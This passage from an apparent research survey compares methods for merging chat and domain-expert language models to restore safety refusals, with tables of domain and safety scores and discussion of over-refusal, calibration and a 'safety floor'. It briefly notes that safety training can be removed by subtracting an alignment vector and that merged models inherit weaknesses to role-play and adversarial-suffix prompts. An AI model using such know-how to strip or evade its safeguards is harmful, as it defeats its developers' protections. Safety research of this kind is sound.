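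AlignMerge is closer to a chat-vector merge than the other two studies are, because its anchor is a full instruction-tuned model. Its safety-aligned model is a separate checkpoint with lower skill scores and much lower toxicity than the anchor, which suggests it had more specialised safety training. The results therefore combine the effects of preserving a chat model's behaviour and adding further safety training.

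AlignMerge could still suit a domain checkpoint trained from the pretrained base. Such a checkpoint differs from the chat anchor by d − c, so moving towards it adds domain changes and removes part of the chat vector. AlignMerge's penalty would limit that removal along the directions that matter most to safety. But the Fisher calculation is reliable only for small changes around the anchor, and long continual pretraining can move the weights much further than the fine-tuning used to test the method.

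## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The merges all build on the formula base + a·d + b·c, sometimes with an extra safety vector, but they differ in almost everything else. The table below compares the main ones. The domain score and safe-response rate columns list the domain checkpoint's result first, then the merged model's. The last column shows the merged model's safety gain as a percentage of the safety gap between the domain checkpoint and the chat model, so 100 means the merged model was as safe as the chat model.

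| Merge | Domain training began from | Domain training, with size where known | Rule, with domain and chat coefficients | Domain score | Safe answers (%) | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Llama 2 | Llama 2 13B base | 3.1 billion tokens, then about 80,000 examples | Addition (1, 1) | Too close to chance | 78.6 → 96.6 | Unknown |
| Cantonese Qwen3 | Qwen3 8B base | 784 million tokens | Addition (1, 1) | 66.3 → 66.7 | Not tested | |
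| Japanese finance | nekomata-14b base | 370 million tokens, five passes | Addition (1, 1) | 52.7 → 51.1 | One question | |
| MergeAlign, medicine | Llama 3 8B base | Medical abstracts | Addition (1, 1) | 61.4 → 61.3 | 29.7 → 98.3 | 99 |
| Same medical models | Llama 3 8B base | Medical abstracts | SLERP (about 0.5, 0.5) | 61.4 → 62.2 | 29.7 → 92.3 | 91 |
| MergeAlign, finance | Llama 3 8B base | Financial news | Addition (1, 1) | 74.5 → 74.1 | 53.0 → 97.9 | 98 |
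| Same finance models | Llama 3 8B base | Financial news | SLERP (about 0.5, 0.5) | 74.5 → 73.2 | 53.0 → 92.4 | 86 |
| MergeAlign, mathematics | Qwen2.5 7B | Mathematics | Addition (1, 1) | Fell | Fell | Below 0 |
| OpenBioLLM and Llama 3 chat | Llama 3 8B | Medicine | TIES, safety-aware search | 71.8 → 73.6 | 48.3 → 96.0 | 96 |
| MAmmoTH2 and Mistral chat | Mistral 7B | Science and mathematics | TIES, safety-aware search | 53.1 → 54.2 | 64.8 → 78.1 | 50 |
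| Primus | Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2.8 billion tokens, two passes, then 835 examples | DARE-TIES (about 0.75, 1) | 2.62 → 2.63 | Only after merging | |
| Medical fine-tune | Llama 3 8B chat | About 4,000 examples | Linear (unpublished, 1) | 57.1 → 57.4 | 61.2 → 95.9 | 92 |
| Reasoning fine-tune | Llama 3 8B chat | About 4,000 examples | Linear (unpublished, 1) | 67.8 → 69.2 | 87.6 → 93.6 | 54 |
| RESTA, five adapters | Llama 2 7B chat | Languages, code and mathematics | Safety vector added at 0.5 (1, 1) | 47.7 → 47.0 | 66.4 → 86.8 | 65 |
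| SafeMERGE, medicine | Llama 3.1 8B chat | PubMedQA | Blend with a safety-trained copy in some layers | 78.8 → 79.0 | 76.5 → 90.9 | 118 |

Apart from the mathematics merge, no average domain score fell by more than 1.7 points. Losses on individual benchmarks can be larger, such as the seven points that MergeAlign's finance model lost on ConvFinQA. Safety varied far more, with merges closing from 50 to 118 per cent of the gap. Only the Chinese merge had both billions of tokens of domain pretraining and safety scores from before and after the chat vector was added.

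### Addition against averaging

MergeAlign's two successful additions closed 98 and 99 per cent of the safety gap, and most of the averages closed less. This may be because averaging weakens the chat vector. If domain training began from the base model, addition keeps that vector at full strength, while an average with domain share k scales it by 1 − k. None of the studies tests this explanation across cases, so it is an inference from their formulas and scores.

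A rough model makes the inference more precise. Suppose that each set of weight changes shifts the tendency to refuse by a fixed amount, and that the shifts add up:

refusal tendency ≈ base model's tendency + a·(effect of d) + b·(effect of c)

Real networks are not this simple, but the formula shows why the starting point and content of domain training matter:

- A medical expert trained from the base model never learned to refuse, so the effect of d may be near zero. The chat coefficient b then decides how often the merged model refuses.
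- An expert trained from the chat model keeps the full chat vector in any average. Its refusals weakened because of the later changes e, and averaging multiplies that damage by λ.
- An expert whose training rewarded harmful answers has a d that works against refusing, and even a full chat vector may not outweigh it.

Thakkar and colleagues provide the best test, because they merged the same experts by both SLERP and addition and graded the answers with the same classifiers. On the medical HH prompts, safety rose as the chat weight increased from 0.3 to 0.7 to 1. If anything, the comparison favours SLERP, because their main results use the best of three SLERP weightings. SLERP scored 0.87 points higher than addition on the medical tests but 0.83 points lower on the financial ones.

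Even this test does not isolate the chat coefficient, because switching from addition to an average also lowers the domain coefficient. Gradient SLERP's good medical score suggests that the choice of layers matters as well.

The half-strength test by Huang and colleagues fits the rough model. Adding half the chat vector was enough for Chinese-Alpaca, whose fine-tuning had already made most of its answers safe, but not for Chinese-LLaMA.

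However, keeping the chat vector at full strength is not always enough. Ma and colleagues did this when merging with an uncensored model, and the merged models still became much less safe. The failed mathematics merge also had a chat coefficient of 1.

Averaging can also work well. The safety-aware search by Hammoud and colleagues closed 96 per cent of the gap for OpenBioLLM by moving only part of the way from the chat model to the expert. OpenBioLLM scored just three points higher than the chat model in biology, so a merge could stay close to the chat model without losing much biology performance. With a stronger expert, staying that close would lose more.

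Comparisons between studies are less reliable. With the same chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MergeAlign closed 99 per cent of the gap in medicine and Hammoud and colleagues' TIES grid search closed 83 per cent, but the experts, prompts and classifiers all differed. The grid search also kept the most accurate merge regardless of safety, whereas Thakkar and colleagues considered both accuracy and safety when comparing coefficients. A better test would merge both medical experts with this chat model, vary a and b separately, and grade every answer with one classifier.

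### Overlap between the two vectors

The rough model treats the domain and chat changes as independent. Hirano and Imajo checked this for their Japanese finance model and found a mean cosine similarity of 0.002 between the two change vectors. The vectors overlapped slightly more in the output head than in most layers, which they attribute to both kinds of training having taught a multilingual model to produce Japanese. They suggest trying TIES or DARE on that layer.

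The cosine helps to predict interference only in combination with the vectors' lengths. Adding a·d to the chat model changes how far the weights move in the chat vector's direction by the fraction

a · (‖d‖ / ‖c‖) · cosine

If the domain and chat vectors are equally long and a = 1, a cosine of 0.002 changes the chat movement by 0.2 per cent. The lowest cosine in the Japanese model, −0.104, would cancel about 10 per cent of the chat movement in that layer, or about half if the domain vector there were five times as long as the chat vector. This calculation covers only the direction of the chat vector, so it can miss conflicts at individual weights.

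In MergeAlign's medical merge, the distances between models imply that the two vectors had about the same length. They do not give the angle, but the distance between the expert and the chat model would, because that distance is ‖d − c‖:

cosine = (‖d‖² + ‖c‖² − ‖d − c‖²) / (2·‖d‖·‖c‖)

If the vectors from the base to the expert and from the base to the chat model were equal in length and at right angles, the two models would be about 1.41 times as far from each other as each is from the base. A developer can calculate all three distances before merging, without running either model.

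Ueda and colleagues instead measured the cosine between each expert's complete weights and the base model's. Their values, 0.979 for the mathematics expert and 0.987 for the Japanese expert, show how far training moved each model, not how much the experts overlap. If the changes are at right angles to the base weights, they are about 21 and 16 per cent as long as those weights. For the fine-tuned Llama 2 models in the same comparison, the figure is between 4 and 8 per cent.

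Merges of closer models gained more over the average of their sources, a statistically significant correlation (p < 0.05). Closeness had no clear relationship to whether a merge beat the better source on each task (p > 0.60), but performance relative to the better source often fell sharply when the cosine between the models was below 0.978.

A merged model can refuse more harmful requests than the average of its sources and still refuse far fewer than the chat model. Suppose an expert refuses 20 per cent of harmful requests, the chat model refuses 90 per cent, and the merged model refuses 65 per cent. The merged model beats the average by 10 points but is 25 points short of the chat model. To succeed, a merge has to match the chat model on safety and the expert on domain skill. A short distance between the models therefore doesn't guarantee success, although a very long one suggests that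 the merge may fail.

### Long pretraining and mathematics

Long continual pretraining is a hard case because it can make the domain vector much longer than the chat vector, so small conflicts in direction matter more.

There is little safety evidence at that scale. Siriwardhana and colleagues trained their securities model on 20 billion tokens, far more than the Chinese model, but did not test it on harmful requests. They also started from a chat model, so even a successful safety test would be weak evidence about adding a chat vector to an expert trained for that long from a base model.

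The number of training tokens is only a rough guide to how far the weights move, because the learning rate and the text also affect this. The Japanese finance model was trained for five passes over its corpus, about 1.85 billion tokens in total, but at a very low learning rate. The length of the domain vector is a more direct measure.

Mathematics is hard for a different reason. Mathematical skill can be too fragile to merge, though it isn't always. MergeAlign's mathematics merge lost both skill and safety, but Ueda and colleagues' mathematics expert improved when they merged it with its base model. The merged model scored on average 1.80 points higher than whichever source model was better on each task, and adding mathematics to the finance expert produced their best model.

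Ueda and colleagues also found that adding the mathematics expert to language-focused models often lowered their scores on language tasks. They suggest that representations of arithmetic and ordinary language conflict. Refusing a request depends on understanding it, so a similar conflict could help explain why MergeAlign's mathematics merge became less safe, but neither team tested this.

The two vectors may differ in length, and the Qwen models may also differ in settings stored outside the weights, such as how a model encodes word positions. Weight arithmetic cannot reconcile such settings, and Thakkar and colleagues do not compare them.

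### The shape of the ratio sweeps

In the medical merges by Hammoud and colleagues and by Farn and colleagues, the domain score hardly changed between settings, while safety changed greatly. The Mistral pair did not follow this pattern.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* describes a finer sweep of merge weights, without a domain-adapted model. Researchers at the University of Cambridge merged each chat model with its own pretrained base to improve calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They tested nine values of λ, the chat model's share, from 0.1 to 0.9. They measured safety with ToxiGen and hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions.

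The next table shows part of the sweep. Higher ToxiGen scores and lower WMDP scores count as safer. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

| Chat share λ | Gemma-3-12B: ToxiGen | Gemma: WMDP | Gemma: IFEval | Gemma: MMLU-Pro | Qwen-2.5-7B: ToxiGen | Qwen: WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 19.4 | 42.4 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
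| 0.1 | 43.2 | 57.2 | 20.9 | 43.2 | 59.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 35.5 | 44.1 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.4 | 43.3 | 58.6 | 40.7 | 44.3 | 57.8 | 61.5 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 47.5 | 44.1 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 55.5 | 43.2 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 76.2 | 41.4 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (chat) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 77.1 | 39.8 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Gemma's MMLU-Pro score peaks at λ = 0.4 and varies by only about one point between 0.1 and 0.7. A developer choosing λ by that score would pick 0.4, where the ToxiGen score is no better than the base model's. The Cambridge team suggests 0.5 as a simple default for accuracy and calibration, but at that value both models' ToxiGen scores are at or below the base level. The team also warns developers to test the safety of any merge they select.

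Reducing λ from 1 to 0.9 removes only a tenth of the chat vector, but the drop in ToxiGen gains is surprisingly large. Gemma kept 98 per cent of the chat model's IFEval gain over the base but only 35 per cent of its ToxiGen gain, and Qwen lost its entire ToxiGen gain. The pattern was very different for refusals in MergeAlign's medical models, where a SLERP merge with a chat weight of just 0.3 closed 72 per cent of the safety gap.

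The tests may account for much of this contrast. Gemma's ToxiGen score stays at exactly 43.2 from the base model to λ = 0.3, which would be odd if the test scored freshly written text. The paper describes ToxiGen as a test of generated toxicity, but the LM Evaluation Harness, the software the team used, normally has the model label statements as hateful or not. A model that gave the same label almost every time would produce a flat score like this. If the team used the labeling version, the sweep measures recognition of hate speech more than refusals, and the sudden drop is weak evidence about how quickly refusals disappear.

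Other sweeps of the merge ratio produced different patterns. Ma and colleagues found that unsafe answers rose fairly steadily as they added more of an uncensored model. No single ratio can be safe for all these models and tests, so a developer would have to measure refusals at several ratios for each new pair of models.

The Cambridge team also tried chat coefficients above 1. The IFEval score fell from 75.4 per cent at 1.1 to 10.3 per cent at 2.0, and accuracy on the hardest MATH problems fell from 55.1 to 0.6 per cent. A developer with an unusually long domain vector therefore cannot safely compensate by doubling the chat vector. This does not count against MergeAlign, whose coefficients also sum to 2, because adding two perpendicular vectors of equal length moves the weights about 1.41 times as far as either one, while doubling a single vector moves them twice as far.

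### The base model as a safety floor

The Cambridge team argues that a pretrained model anyone can download sets a "safety floor". A merge between that model and its chat version should be at least as safe as the base, so releasing the merge adds no new risk. Song and Zheng make the related observation that anyone can remove safety training from an open model by subtracting its alignment vector.

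The sweep's own figures do not quite support the claim that every merge is at least as safe as the base model. All nine Qwen merges scored lower on ToxiGen than the base, by 1.0 to 2.5 points. All nine Gemma merges scored higher on hazardous knowledge than both the base and the chat model. These differences are small and could be due to chance.

The argument is much weaker for merges with domain experts. A merge between a base and its chat model lies on the line base + λ·c. Adding an expert adds a·d, which moves the weights off that line, so tests along the line are no evidence about the result. For example, some of Hammoud and colleagues' three-model merges were less safe than all their source models.

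Domain training may also add dangerous knowledge that the base model lacks. A stable WMDP score is unsurprising when both source models have similar knowledge, but a merge with a chemistry or virology model could score much higher. Such a model may also follow instructions well enough to give usable answers from that knowledge, which a base model often fails to do. If a company trained it on private data, the public did not already have access to its abilities.

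Finally, the argument is about how much risk releasing a model adds, not whether the model is suitable for its users. A hospital would not accept a medical assistant merely because it was as safe as a base model that was never trained to refuse harmful requests.

### What the safety scores leave out

Most of the safety scores are the share of safe answers to plainly worded harmful requests, usually in English. A model can score high and still refuse many harmless requests. *Signature-Guided Capacity Occupancy* reports scores on XSTest, which checks for such refusals, for general merges, and Trend Micro reports one for Primus, but MergeAlign, the safety-aware search and SafeMERGE include no such test. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) reports that existing merge methods, applied directly, failed to resolve the conflict between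 safety and "over-safety", its term for excessive refusal.

Suppose a hospital assistant receives 10,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful and 500 are harmless but sound dangerous. Raising the rate of safe responses to the harmful requests from 90 to 98 per cent would prevent about one harmful answer. Fifty more people would fail to get help if the refusal rate for the 500 that only sound dangerous rose by ten percentage points. If Primus's published scores are pass rates, it refused harmless XSTest prompts ten percentage points more often than its chat model did.

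General test prompts also rarely resemble harmful requests from a specialist. A doctor might ask in clinical terms how to conceal an overdose, or a trader might describe market manipulation as an order strategy. Domain training probably changes how a model processes this vocabulary more than how it processes everyday language, so it might interfere most with refusals of these requests. The classifier could also miss harm in a technical answer.

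Arazzi and colleagues used harmful questions specific to each of eight fields, but they tested repairs to adapters, not the addition of a chat vector. Song and Zheng describe transferring clinical expertise without weakening safety as an open challenge.

Refusals may not carry over to other languages either. After RESTA, Bhardwaj and colleagues' adapter models gave unsafe answers almost three times as often in Chinese as in English. A multilingual test should also record the language of each answer, since some of Huang and colleagues' merged models replied to Chinese prompts in English.

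The merged models were less safe when given adversarial prompts than when given direct requests. After Huang and colleagues added the chat vector to their fine-tuned Chinese model, it gave unsafe answers about nine times as often to role-play prompts as to ordinary ones. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports that merged models refused nearly all plain harmful requests but inherited weaknesses to adversarial prompts from their shared ancestor. The source models in that study were already aligned, so the result does not show whether merging can restore lost refusals.

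Adding the chat vector may also make a model overconfident, which matters in medicine even when every request is harmless. The Cambridge team found that chat training raised average confidence on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from around 40 per cent to over 90 per cent without a matching gain in accuracy. For Gemma-3-12B on MMLU-Pro, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02 for the base model, 0.53 for the chat model and 0.27 for an equal merge. Adding a chat vector at full strength could therefore lead a medical model to refuse harmful requests but also to give wrong answers with too much confidence. MergeAlign's medical tests measured accuracy but not calibration.
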